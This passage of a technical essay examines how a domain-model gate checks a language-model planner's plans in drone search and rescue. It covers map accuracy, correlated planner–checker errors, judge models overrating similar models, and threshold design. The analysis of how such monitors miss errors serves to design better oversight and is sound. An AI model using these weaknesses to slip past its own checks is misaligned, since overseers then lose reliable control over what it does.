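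Rings don't account for rivers and cliffs. Using them also means assuming that the person has stopped moving by the time the search begins, which may have been reasonable when it took hours to assemble a team. *Terrain-Informed UAV Path Planning for Mountain Search* points out that drones can arrive while the person is still walking.

### How pSAR builds its map

In the mitten system, a program called pSAR draws the map. It builds its estimate from the terrain instead of using rings. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues describe the steps in their paper but omit the full mathematics.

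1. **Divide the ground.** pSAR lays a grid over the region and labels each cell as trail, road, forest, stream and so on, using government map data and a neural network that classifies satellite images. It groups neighbouring cells with the same label and splits large groups into compact areas that a drone could search.
2. **Work out where the person could have got to.** From the last known point, pSAR finds the quickest route to every cell. Each step from one cell to the next takes the distance divided by a walking speed, which depends on the ground, the slope, any water, the weather and the person's age and fitness. Cells within reach in the time elapsed get a high weight. Beyond that limit the weight fades gradually, since nobody knows the person's exact pace.
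3. **Work out what would attract them.** Lost people tend to follow or head for certain features. pSAR has 11 types, including roads, shorelines, woodland edges and buildings. Each raises the weight of nearby cells, by an amount that depends on the kind of person and fades with distance. Multiplying the effects of all the features gives the cell's *affinity*.
4. **Multiply reachability by affinity.** The product is the cell's probability. A trail that the girl could not have reached scores low, and so does a reachable patch of ground with nothing to draw her there.
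5. **Score each search area.** pSAR adds up the cells in an area, divides by the number of cells not yet searched, and rescales so that the scores of all areas sum to 1.

Suppose a meadow lies across a river, 300 metres from the last known point, and the nearest bridge is two kilometres upstream. On a ring map, the meadow would be one of the first places to search. pSAR uses the quickest route, which is over four kilometres long, and a three-year-old would probably not have covered that distance in three hours.

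The final step changes what the numbers mean. Take three areas, with invented figures:

| Area | Unsearched cells | Probability of area | Probability per cell | pSAR-style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 20 | 0.30 | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| Stream bank | 10 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.36 |
| Meadow | 200 | 0.60 | 0.003 | 0.11 |

The girl is most likely to be in the meadow, yet the meadow scores lowest because it would take so long to search. This ranking is sensible for deciding where to send a drone first. But the score is no longer the probability that she is in the area, so a rule such as "block anything under 5%" would mean something quite different if applied to the last column. The score also shrinks as the number of areas grows. With 100 equally good areas, each gets 0.01. pSAR's gate largely avoids these problems by comparing areas with one another instead of using a fixed probability threshold.

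The score also has no term for detection. A densely wooded bank and a bare one can score the same, even though a drone would see far less of the wooded one.

Because pSAR multiplies its factors, one very low factor can nearly rule out a cell. This suits a veto but is risky when that factor is wrong. If the assumed walking speed through brush is too low, the cells beyond the brush get almost no probability, however attractive they are. *Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling* instead takes an unweighted average of five models, covering distance, direction, elevation, watersheds and closeness to tracks or water. A cell that scores near zero in one model can still get a fair score from the other four. That map would block fewer good plans because of a single bad assumption, but it would also be less likely to rule out the far side of a cliff.

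Multiplying can also count the same fact twice. People walk faster on trails, which raises the reachability of cells along them, and the affinity step then boosts those cells again. A cell near both a road and a building gets both boosts in full, even if the building is only there because of the road. Each boost may be reasonable alone, but together they could concentrate too much probability in those cells.

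The model may also handle distance poorly. Reachability is high for every cell the person had time to reach, so it doesn't by itself reproduce the clustering of finds near the starting point. Affinity might make up for some of that, but nobody has published a check. The trial of the mitten system measured how the gate treated plans in constructed scenarios, and did not compare the map with where searchers had found people.

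### How accurate lost-person maps are

Sava and colleagues made that comparison for simpler maps. They took 376 past searches with reliable coordinates for both the starting point and the find location. For each search, they drew a map as if the search were about to begin, then measured how highly the map ranked the true location. Each map covered 25 by 25 kilometres, centred on the starting point.

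Let r be the share of the map that ranks above the true location, counting half of any ties. The score is

R = (0.5 − r) / 0.5.

A perfect map scores 1, a random one averages 0, and the worst possible map scores −1. Solving the formula for r gives r = (1 − R) / 2, so a score of 0.78 means that 11% of the map ranked above the place where the person was found. If searchers worked through the map in order, at a steady pace and with perfect detection, they would cover 11% of it on average before reaching the person.

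| Map | Score | Share searched before the find | Area searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watersheds | 0.61 | 19% | about 120 km² |
| Distance rings | 0.78 | 11% | about 70 km² |
| Rings and watersheds combined | 0.81 | 10% | about 60 km² |

The watershed map counts how many ridge lines separate a place from the starting point, on the theory that people rarely cross them. The map is the same for every type of person. Adding it to the rings gave a small but statistically significant improvement (p = 0.017).

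These scores make the maps look more useful for a veto than they are. Much of a map's score comes from ranking the centre of a very large area above its corners. Seventy square kilometres is slightly more than the whole region in the Kittitas County scenario, and the planner there was choosing among patches of ground within a few hundred metres of a pair of mittens. A ring map gives nearly all of those patches the same value. Judging the stream-bank plan requires a map that distinguishes between nearby areas, and a score averaged over 625 square kilometres barely measures that.

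Accuracy also varied by region. The rings scored 0.84 in New York and 0.82 in Yosemite but only 0.63 in Arizona, where 18% of the map ranked above the average find. A team that set its gate using New York searches could expect more false vetoes in Arizona.

### Why a good ranking can still give bad probabilities

The score depends only on the order in which a map ranks places, so it can't measure calibration. For example, suppose a map gives three areas of equal size probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Squaring these numbers and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The score stays the same, but a gate that blocks anything under 0.15 now blocks the third area.

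Rings do make one claim that is easy to check, because each states what share of people it should contain. A separate count in the same paper sorts 355 cases by ring:

| Ring | Share of people it should contain | Share it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 25% | 29% |
| Second | 50% | 53% |
| Third | 75% | 69% |
| Outermost | 95% | 91% |

Koester defined the 95% ring to leave 5% of people outside, so a gate that vetoed every search beyond it would be wrong about one missing person in 20 even if the model were perfectly calibrated. In this sample, 33 of the 355 people were outside, or about one in 11, when a well-calibrated ring would have left out about 18. The gap is too large to put down to chance, and it makes a veto more dangerous because the gate would rule out a person's actual location more often than expected. The rings were most overconfident about the people who had gone furthest,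 for whom an unusual clue would be most useful.

The tests were not fully independent of the models either. The 376 cases came from the same database that supplied the ring distances, so some of them were probably used to set the rings. This overlap matters less because the ring tables summarise far more searches than these, and because the 199 Yosemite cases became available only during the study. The rings scored 0.82 on the Yosemite cases, above their overall average.

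There is more reason to doubt the combined map's score, because Sava and colleagues calculated the map's probabilities from 355 cases, most of which they also used to score it. Its lead over the rings was only 0.025, and some of that could disappear on new searches.

### Simulated walkers

Many researchers now build *agent-based models*, which simulate thousands of people starting from the last known point and record where they go. These models can account for both terrain and time, so they should outperform rings, though it is surprisingly hard to find out whether they do.

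Hashimoto, Heintzman and colleagues (2022), in *An agent-based model reveals lost person behavior*, gave simulated hikers six behaviours, such as following a trail, walking in a straight line, staying put and retracing their steps. They tried 462 mixtures of these behaviours on 65 real searches and averaged the best ones into a typical hiker, who walks in one direction 56% of the time and follows routes 38% of the time. To test this averaged hiker, they recalculated the average 65 times, each time leaving out one search and then predicting it. In 58.5% of the searches, the averaged hiker did better than 95% of the original mixtures.

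That test used unseen cases, but it didn't measure what a gate needs. It compared settings of the same model with each other, not with rings. It also used the point on each simulated path that came closest to the true location at any time within 100 hours, and a search team doesn't know which point that is. The researchers had also excluded everyone found within a kilometre of the start, which removed many of the people whose locations rings predict best.

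Ewers, Anderson and Thomson (2024), in *Predictive Probability Density Mapping for Search and Rescue*, simulated hikers on the Scottish island of Arran and compared the types of ground where the hikers ended up to those in historical records. The simulation's divergence from the records was 62, compared with 159 for random locations and 306 for an earlier version of the model (lower is better). Because the comparison covers only types of ground, a model can score well by putting the right share of people on open ground, even if it puts them on the wrong hillside.

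More recent work has added little that a gate's designers could use. In a 2025 conference paper, *Visualising Agent-Based Model Outputs to Enhance Decision-Making in Search and Rescue Operations*, Dacey, Whitsed and Laidlaw describe a model based on GPS tracks of volunteers walking at four Australian sites. They say they validated it with real search data but give no accuracy figures. They also found no evidence that search teams use any spatial model other than the rings in live operations. The abstract of a 2025 Virginia Tech dissertation, *Modeling Human Movement in the Wilderness*, also reports validation against real incidents without saying how accurate the model was.

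Some of the newest field data is about the searchers. Hashimoto, Aung and colleagues (2026, *Speed, slope, and synchrony*) analysed 61 GPS tracks of search teams from 13 cases, because few of coordinators' assumptions about search teams had been checked against such data. Work like this could eventually improve estimates of d, which matter as much to the update as the map does.

*Terrain-Aware Thompson Sampling* provides the best recent evidence on whether a terrain map improves a search. It tested the same simulated drones with its terrain map and with a blank one. In a region of 3.8 square kilometres, the drones with the terrain map found the person at least as often, and their advantage grew with the number of drones. However, they were often no faster and sometimes slower. The simulations used only three real cases, each repeated ten times for every setting, so they are better evidence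 of how the drones behave than of how often the map is right.

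## Checking that the model does not share the planner's errors

If a domain model tends to be wrong on the same searches as the planner, its gate will pass many of the plans that most need blocking, no matter how accurate the model is on average.

### The formula for joint failure

Suppose the planner is wrong in a share p of cases and the domain model in a share q. If they fail independently, both are wrong in pq of cases. In general, the share is

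pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)),

where r is the correlation between their failures. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Score each model 1 when it fails and 0 when it doesn't. The covariance of the two scores is the joint failure rate minus pq, and r is that covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations, √(p(1 − p)) and √(q(1 − q)).

With p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, independent errors would give a joint failure rate of 2%. A correlation of r = 0.3 adds 0.3 × 0.12, or 3.6 percentage points, which brings the rate to 5.6%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 plans. The domain model counts as wrong whenever its gate passes a wrong plan or blocks a right one.

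| Per 1,000 plans | Independent failures | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plans blocked | 80 | 44 |
| Wrong plans passed (missed errors) | 20 | 56 |
| Right plans blocked (false vetoes) | 180 | 144 |
| Right plans passed | 720 | 756 |

The planner's error rate is the same in both columns, and so is the domain model's, but the correlated gate catches 44% of wrong plans instead of 80%. It also blocks fewer plans in total, 188 instead of 260, so its operators could easily mistake it for the better gate.

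A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it may sound, because r can't exceed 0.67 with these error rates. At r = 0.67, the domain model misses every one of the planner's errors. Correlation also matters more as both models improve. If each fails in 1% of cases, both fail together in one of every 10,000 cases when their errors are independent, but in about 31 when r = 0.3.

Developers can't predict how well a gate will work from the separate error rates of the planner and the domain model, because the two can fail on the same cases. This can happen when both draw on the same background knowledge, when they use the same evidence during the search, or when a language model helped build the domain model. It can also happen because some cases are hard for any method.

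### The same background knowledge

A planner's training text probably includes many of the manuals and studies that a map's builders consult. The overlap can be closer when one team makes both the planner and the model that checks it. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes CAIRN, a search system from the same university group as the mitten system. The team gave CAIRN's language model 73 pieces of advice compiled from the search and rescue literature. They based the probabilities in its Bayesian checker on documented behaviour of lost people, using their own judgement for the exact values.

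Knowledge shared by the planner and the domain model does no harm when it is correct. But if both models expect a lost small child to stay close to the last known point, and the child has followed a dog up a ravine, both will be wrong. The same can happen in medicine when the planner uses a clinical score it learned in training and the domain model calculates the same score.

The best measurements of shared error compare language models with one another. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined answers from over 350 models. One leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer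 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 have no publicly stated connection, yet they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

Shared errors are a serious problem when a language model acts as judge, because a judge that would have made the same mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

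Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark answers from 39 others without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Across the judges, the correlation between the marks a model received and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. This was partly because better models are both more accurate and more like the judges, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Separately, they compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

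Some of this agreement may come from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong, and in some cases the models agreed because the test was flawed. The 60% figure measures how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, so it doesn't estimate r, which depends on how often both get the same question wrong.

Even so, the two studies are good evidence that a second language model is a weak check on the first. They don't show how strongly a planner's errors correlate with those of a statistical model, because they tested only language models. The mitten trial doesn't show this either, since it didn't record which plans were wrong.

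### The same evidence during the search

A domain model with its own sources can still acquire the planner's errors during a search. CAIRN is a useful example because its designers published the arithmetic.

CAIRN holds a probability for each of five search strategies, such as following trails or searching waterways. It uses these probabilities to decide whether drones may change strategy without a person's approval. When a drone finds an object, GPT-4o rates the object's relevance, works out what it implies for the search, rates its confidence in that interpretation and picks the strategy that fits. A vision system supplies a confidence rating for the identification of the object. CAIRN converts High, Medium and Low ratings to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, then combines them as

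α = λR + (1 − λ)(μC_cv + (1 − μ)C_interp).

R is the relevance, C_cv the vision confidence and C_interp the confidence in the interpretation. In their worked example, the designers set the weights λ and μ to 0.5 each. CAIRN then multiplies the probability of the chosen strategy by 1 + α and rescales all five probabilities to sum to 1.

Suppose a drone finds a hat beside a lake. The relevance is High (0.8), the vision confidence is Medium (0.4) and the confidence in the interpretation is High (0.8). Then

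α = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.7.

If the waterways strategy started at 0.20, its new probability is

(1.7 × 0.20) / (1.7 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 0.34 / 1.14 = 0.30.

GPT-4o's ratings contribute 0.6 of the 0.7, and GPT-4o also chose which strategy to raise. If the hat is someone else's, the planner will propose searching the wrong place, and the checker's estimate will shift towards that place too.

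Cleland-Huang and colleagues observed a misreading of this kind when they showed a language model a picture of a damaged blue bicycle and told it that the missing cyclist had been riding a red one. The model labelled the bicycle relevant in response to one query and irrelevant in response to another. In a live search, the checker's probabilities would have depended on which answer the model returned.

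A single clue has a limited effect because 1 + α can't exceed 1.8 with these ratings, but the effects of repeated clues compound. Three misread clues as strong as the hat, perhaps all dropped by one unrelated hiker, would raise the strategy's probability from 0.20 to 0.55. The formula doesn't account for clues with a common source. It also raises the probability for any clue linked to the strategy, however weak. Three Low ratings give α = 0.1, which raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.22.

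CAIRN's published sequence checks a plan before updating the map. A misread clue can therefore distort later checks, but it can't help to approve the plan it prompted. The mitten system reverses this order. Once the planner rates a clue as medium relevance or higher, pSAR updates the map, and the gate uses the new map to check the plan that the clue prompted. This makes approval more likely whether or not the planner read the clue correctly. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues themselves warn of confirmation bias when the checker's evidence overlaps with the language model's.

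The trial is somewhat reassuring because the planner correctly dismissed all ten irrelevant clues. But with only ten clues, a true error rate as high as 26% could plausibly have produced the same result. The irrelevant clues also seem to have been easy to dismiss. In the search for the three-year-old, the clue was an old boot. Another child's mittens would have been a much harder test.

If the map left out clues altogether, the gate would block good plans to follow up real ones. A better update would include each clue but allow for the chance that it was misread. In the earlier mitten calculation, the clue was three times as likely if the girl was at the stream, which raised the probability for the stream bank from 10% to 25%. Suppose instead that only 70% of clues with this rating belong to the missing person, and that the rest are equally likely wherever she is. The factor of three becomes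 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1, or 2.4, and the probability rises to only 21%. The 70% would have to come from past clues that people had checked, not from the planner's stated confidence.

### A domain model built with a language model's help

A language model can also influence the domain model before the search begins. *LMPath* (Diller, Cladera and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that draws a search map for whatever object the user names. If the object is a car, GPT-4o-mini lists places where cars are usually found, such as parking lots, roads and driveways. A vision model, SAM 3, then marks those places on satellite images. The program adds up the marked areas, giving each kind of place the same weight, and rescales the map to sum to 1.

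Diller and colleagues tested these maps in simulated searches for a randomly chosen car, with 50 trials in each of two environments. A route based on the map found the car sooner than an efficient sweep of the whole area in 66% of trials in one environment and 88% in the other. However, they used the maps to plan flights, not to veto plans.

If such a map were used to veto a language model's plans, it could share the planner's errors. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly lists playgrounds as a likely place to find a particular missing child, a planner with similar training may well propose a playground, and the map will support the plan. Omissions are just as troublesome, because a place that matches none of the labels gets a probability of exactly zero. If neither model lists drainage culverts, the planner won't propose searching one, and the veto would block a person's plan to do so.

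Language models can also supply the probabilities for a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities. One table might give the chance of lung cancer for smokers and for non-smokers. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could fill in the tables of 80 published networks. Their estimates were closer to the published values than uniform or random numbers were. Combining the estimates with data also worked better than using data alone.

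Their method treats the language model's estimate as if it were α extra observations (this α is unrelated to CAIRN's). The combined probability of outcome i is

p_i = (αq_i + c_i) / (α + n),

where q_i is the language model's probability, c_i is the number of real cases with that outcome, and n is the number of real cases in that row of the table. The language model's share of the result is therefore α / (α + n). With α = 10, it has a 1% share in a row with 990 cases and an 83% share in a row with two.

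This is a sensible way to fill gaps in the data, and it may well make the domain model more accurate. But it also makes the model less independent of a language-model planner, especially in rare situations, where records are few and the planner is perhaps most likely to need checking. Anyone who uses such a network as a veto should report n for the rows behind each verdict. They can also replace the language model's estimates with uniform ones and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the veto depends on one language model's estimates to check another's plan.

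### Cases that are hard for any method

The planner and the domain model can fail on the same cases even if separate teams build them from different sources and with no shared ratings, because some cases are hard for everyone. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are experimenting with the idea again now that language models can write the versions cheaply.

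*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

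Even the least reliable program was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs. One from California failed on all of them too, although it failed on fewer than one in a thousand inputs overall. The correlation between these two programs' failures was about 0.59, the highest possible given their failure rates.

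The students made the same mistakes independently. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. These were small programs written by students, so the tenfold figure may not carry over to other software, let alone maps.

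Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, had already shown why separate development isn't enough. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Let θ(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams work independently, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

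E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The rate at which two programs fail together is the rate expected under independence plus the variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so in practice the programs will fail together more often than independence predicts. One program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes it more likely that the other has failed too.

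When hard inputs are rare, two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. In an invented example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs and a pair fails together on 0.37%. If the failures were independent, the pair would fail together on 0.003%.

This model assumes that both teams use the same sort of method, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. If methods A and B have difficulties θ_A and θ_B, the joint failure rate is

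E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, so two different methods can in theory do better than independence. Suppose 90% of searches are ordinary and 10% are hard for the planner, and compare two domain models that are each wrong 20% of the time:

| | Ordinary searches | Hard searches | Overall | Wrong together with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner wrong | 5% | 55% | 10% | – |
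| Map A wrong | 12% | 92% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Map B wrong | 22% | 2% | 20% | 1.1% |

Map A and the planner fail together at the rate given at the start of this section, even though they exchange no information. Map B is worse than Map A on ordinary searches, but it lets through only a fifth as many wrong plans.

The best theoretical argument for a domain-model veto is that the model and the planner should make different errors. A planner that works from descriptions should fail on different searches from a map based on walking times. Engineers use the same principle, known as functional diversity, when they give an aircraft instruments that measure its speed in physically different ways. But both methods would fail on some searches. If a missing child has accepted a lift to the next town, the planner will probably propose somewhere nearby and the map will probably not veto it.

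A second method can still help even when its failures are correlated with the first's. Littlewood and colleagues report that when Knight and Leveson grouped their programs into threes and took a majority vote, the average group was about ten times as reliable as the average single program, but some groups were much less reliable than some single programs. The average benefit of adding a checker is therefore a poor guide to the benefit for any particular planner and checker.

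### Measuring shared failures

The most direct test is to run both models on cases with known outcomes and tabulate their joint failures, as at the start of the section. The planner's wrong plans are the most informative. With the same error rates as before, the gate should pass about 4 of every 20 wrong plans if failures are independent, and about 11 if r is 0.3. Twenty wrong plans are usually enough to distinguish the two rates, but a planner that is wrong 10% of the time needs about 200 cases to produce them.

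Goel and colleagues describe a summary of such a table called *error consistency*,

k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected),

where "observed" is the share of cases in which the two models are both right or both wrong, and "expected" is the share that independence would give. In the example with r = 0.3, these are 81.2% and 74%, so k is 0.28. Independent models score 0.

Either number can mislead if the threshold is too lenient. A gate that approves everything is wrong exactly when the planner is wrong, so r and k are both 1 even if the domain model has nothing in common with the planner. Developers can check for this by testing the gate on wrong plans from another source, such as volunteers who have read the same briefing. If the gate catches 80% of the volunteers' wrong plans but only 44% of the planner's, a lenient threshold can't be the whole explanation. The planner's errors might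 be subtler, but that would also be a reason to trust the gate less with this planner.

A researcher could also measure shared errors between a language model and a statistical model directly, without the gate. Using the case descriptions for Sava and colleagues' 376 past searches, the researcher would ask a planner where to search in each case, then count how often the planner's areas and an equally large set of the map's top areas both miss the find location. The main difficulty is that the planner's training data might include news reports of some cases.

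Developers should look closely at the cases where both models seem to fail, whichever test they use, because the recorded answer may be wrong, as with the flawed exam questions.

### Tracing inputs and keeping a clean map

Developers can look for shared errors before they have any outcome data by tracing each input of the domain model to its source. For the mitten system, the result looks roughly like this:

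| Input to the map | Source | Overlap with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Last known point and time elapsed | Reports about the missing person | The planner uses them to decide who should search, but not where |
| Terrain labels | Government maps and an image classifier | The planner chooses among areas with the same labels |
| Walking speeds | Published studies | The planner may have learned them in training |
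| Clue location | The drone's position estimate | The planner uses the same location |
| Clue relevance | The planner's rating | Complete |

The planner picks search areas from the clue and the terrain around it, without using the last known point. The walking time from that point is therefore new information, and probably the map's most useful contribution as a check. The terrain labels are less independent than they look, because one labeling error can affect both the planner and the map. If the classifier labels a marsh as a meadow, the planner may propose searching it and the map may show it as easy to cross.

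The relevance rating is the easiest overlap to remove. Developers can keep a second copy of the map that never receives the planner's outputs. This copy still changes as time passes and as drones finish searching areas, but a clue can't change it just because the planner rated the clue relevant. Running it should take little computation, since pSAR generates maps quickly. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues in effect tested both versions, because they ran their gate with and without clue updates.

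The gate can then check each plan against both copies of the map. Suppose it requires a probability of at least 15%, and the stream bank has a probability of 10% on the clean map and 25% on the updated one. The plan passes only because of how the planner read the mittens, so a person should look at the photograph before the drones move. Rejecting the plan automatically would be a mistake, because a real clue in an unexpected place produces the same pattern as a misread one.

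A person who confirms that the mittens are the girl's can use them to update the clean map as well. That copy will still contain any errors in the terrain labels. If a verdict depends on whether the girl could have crossed a piece of ground, the reviewer can check the terrain label there against a recent aerial photograph.

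## Turning probabilities into accept, review or reject

The gate's rule matters as much as the map, because two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same plan.

### pSAR's gate

The mitten system's gate compares the proposed area with the other areas on pSAR's map, using two measures:

- **Percentile rank**, r, is the area's position when all areas are sorted by score, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst.
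- **Ratio to the top**, ρ, is the area's score divided by the best area's score.

Either measure can mislead by itself. If all the areas score about the same, a tiny difference can move one from the top of the list to the bottom. If one area scores far above the rest, the second-best area still ranks high even if its score is a hundredth of the best.

The gate accepts a plan only if both measures reach their acceptance thresholds. If they don't, it sends the plan to a person for review as long as at least one measure reaches a lower review threshold. Otherwise it rejects the plan. Review also blocks a plan until someone approves it.

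The thresholds depend on how spread out the map is. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues measure this with *normalised entropy*,

H = −(1 / log K) × Σ q log q,

where K is the number of areas, q is an area's score, and the sum covers all areas. H is 0 when one area has the entire score and 1 when all areas score the same. Each threshold has a strict value for H = 0 and a loose one for H = 1, and the gate moves between them in proportion:

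threshold = strict + H × (loose − strict).

The reasoning is that a plan is suspicious if it contradicts a confident map, while a flat map gives little reason to prefer one area to another.

### An example with five areas

Suppose five areas score 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The sum in the formula is 1.415 and log 5 is 1.609, so H is 0.88. The gate therefore treats the map as nearly flat, even though the best area scores eight times as high as the worst.

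The latest version of the paper, from March 2026, doesn't give the threshold values. The ones below are illustrative.

| Threshold | Strict (H = 0) | Loose (H = 1) | At H = 0.88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept: rank | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Accept: ratio | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Review: rank | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Review: ratio | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

With these values, the gate would give the following verdicts:

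| Area | Score | Rank | Ratio | Verdict | Verdict with strict thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Accept | Accept |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.63 | Accept | Review |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Review | Reject |
| Fourth | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Review | Reject |
| Fifth | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.13 | Reject | Reject |

The third area misses both acceptance thresholds but reaches both review thresholds, so a person reviews the plan. The fourth qualifies for review on its ratio alone. The entropy adjustment changes the verdict for three of the five areas.

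Entropy stays high even for maps that most people would call decisive. If one area scored 0.80 and the other four 0.05 each, H would be 0.48, and the thresholds would sit about halfway between strict and loose. If one of 100 areas held half the total and the rest shared the other half equally, H would be 0.65. The strict thresholds may therefore rarely apply, and a team should calculate H for some real maps before choosing the loose thresholds.

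H also differs from uncertainty about where the girl is, because pSAR's scores are per cell. A map might put 90% of the probability on a meadow of 900 cells and spread the other 10% evenly over nine patches of 10 cells each. Every cell then has nearly the same probability, so the ten scores are nearly equal and H is close to 1. The gate therefore uses its loosest thresholds, even though, according to the map, she is probably in the meadow.

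Percentile rank has a different weakness. It depends on where someone draws the edge of the search region. Suppose the region grows to include five more areas, all beyond the girl's reach and scoring zero. The fifth area's rank rises from 0 to 0.56, because it now scores higher than five of the nine others. H falls to 0.61, which raises the review threshold for rank, but only to 0.52, so the plan to search the fifth area moves from reject to review although nothing about that area has changed.

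The rank test also works poorly on a map with almost no information. If 100 areas score nearly the same, they all pass the ratio tests, but only the top 30 or so meet the loose rank threshold for acceptance. The gate would send the rest to a person because of trivial differences in score. Developers could avoid this by dropping the rank test when H is close to 1.

It is also debatable whether uncertainty should loosen the gate at all. Alarcón Granadeno and colleagues want more human involvement when the map is uncertain, and the looser review thresholds do send some plans to review that would otherwise be rejected. But the acceptance thresholds loosen too, so the second area in the example is accepted without human review. Elsewhere, they recommend conservative modes or human oversight when the checker's confidence in its own output is low. Entropy is a poor measure of that confidence, since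 a map built around the wrong last known point can still be sharply peaked.

### A fixed probability cut-off

A simpler gate would block any plan to search an area with less than, say, a 10% chance of containing the girl. This rule is easy to explain, and adding unreachable areas to the map doesn't change its verdict. It assumes calibrated probabilities and areas of similar size, since splitting an area lowers the probability of each part.

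A fixed cut-off can fail badly when the model lacks a crucial fact. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm tilted an opaque bottle that could be empty or full of rice, and a model predicted from camera images whether the next movement would cause a spill. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the predicted risk was below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. A gate that blocked only movements with a predicted risk of 20% or more would have let all of those through. When the model also received data from a touch sensor, it made this mistake only once.

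Even a model with good calibration overall can be wrong about a particular kind of case. Suppose there are two searches for hikers for every search for a toddler. Areas the map rates at 10% could contain the person in 4% of hiker searches and 22% of toddler searches, which averages to 10%. A cut-off at 12% would block all of these areas, including those in toddler searches, where the true probability is well above the cut-off. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) makes a similar point about its own gate, which decides when a small language model should hand a step to a larger one. The gate's good average calibration doesn't limit the chance of a wrong decision in any particular case.

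### A cut-off set from past cases

*Conformal calibration* sets the cut-off by counting past cases, so the model's stated probabilities don't have to be right. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, use it for a filter that refuses unsafe robot actions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Collect n unsafe actions that nobody used to build the model.
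2. Have the model score each one, with higher scores meaning more danger.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate δ, round δ(n + 1) down to a whole number k, and refuse any new action that scores at least as high as the kth lowest score.

If the next unsafe action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the ranking. The chance that it falls below the kth lowest score is k / (n + 1), which is at most δ. Mootz and colleagues had 598 unsafe actions and chose δ = 2%, so their cut-off was the 11th lowest score.

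This assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the old cases and the new one could have come in any order with equal probability. For δ = 2%, the procedure also needs at least n = 49 failures. A planner that is wrong 10% of the time would take about 490 plans to produce them, and someone would have to identify the wrong ones.

The guarantee limits missed errors but not false vetoes. Mootz and colleagues tested three filters on a ball that a planner steers through a maze containing a block in a random place. The first filter used the planner's own internal summary of the camera image. The second used a similar summary from a model that had also trained on examples of safe and unsafe actions. The third used a separate network trained only on such examples. All three let through about 2% of unsafe actions, as intended, but they refused 30%, 32% and 16% of safe ones. Lower miss rates cost more:

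| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's summary | Safe actions refused, separate network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 7.2% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

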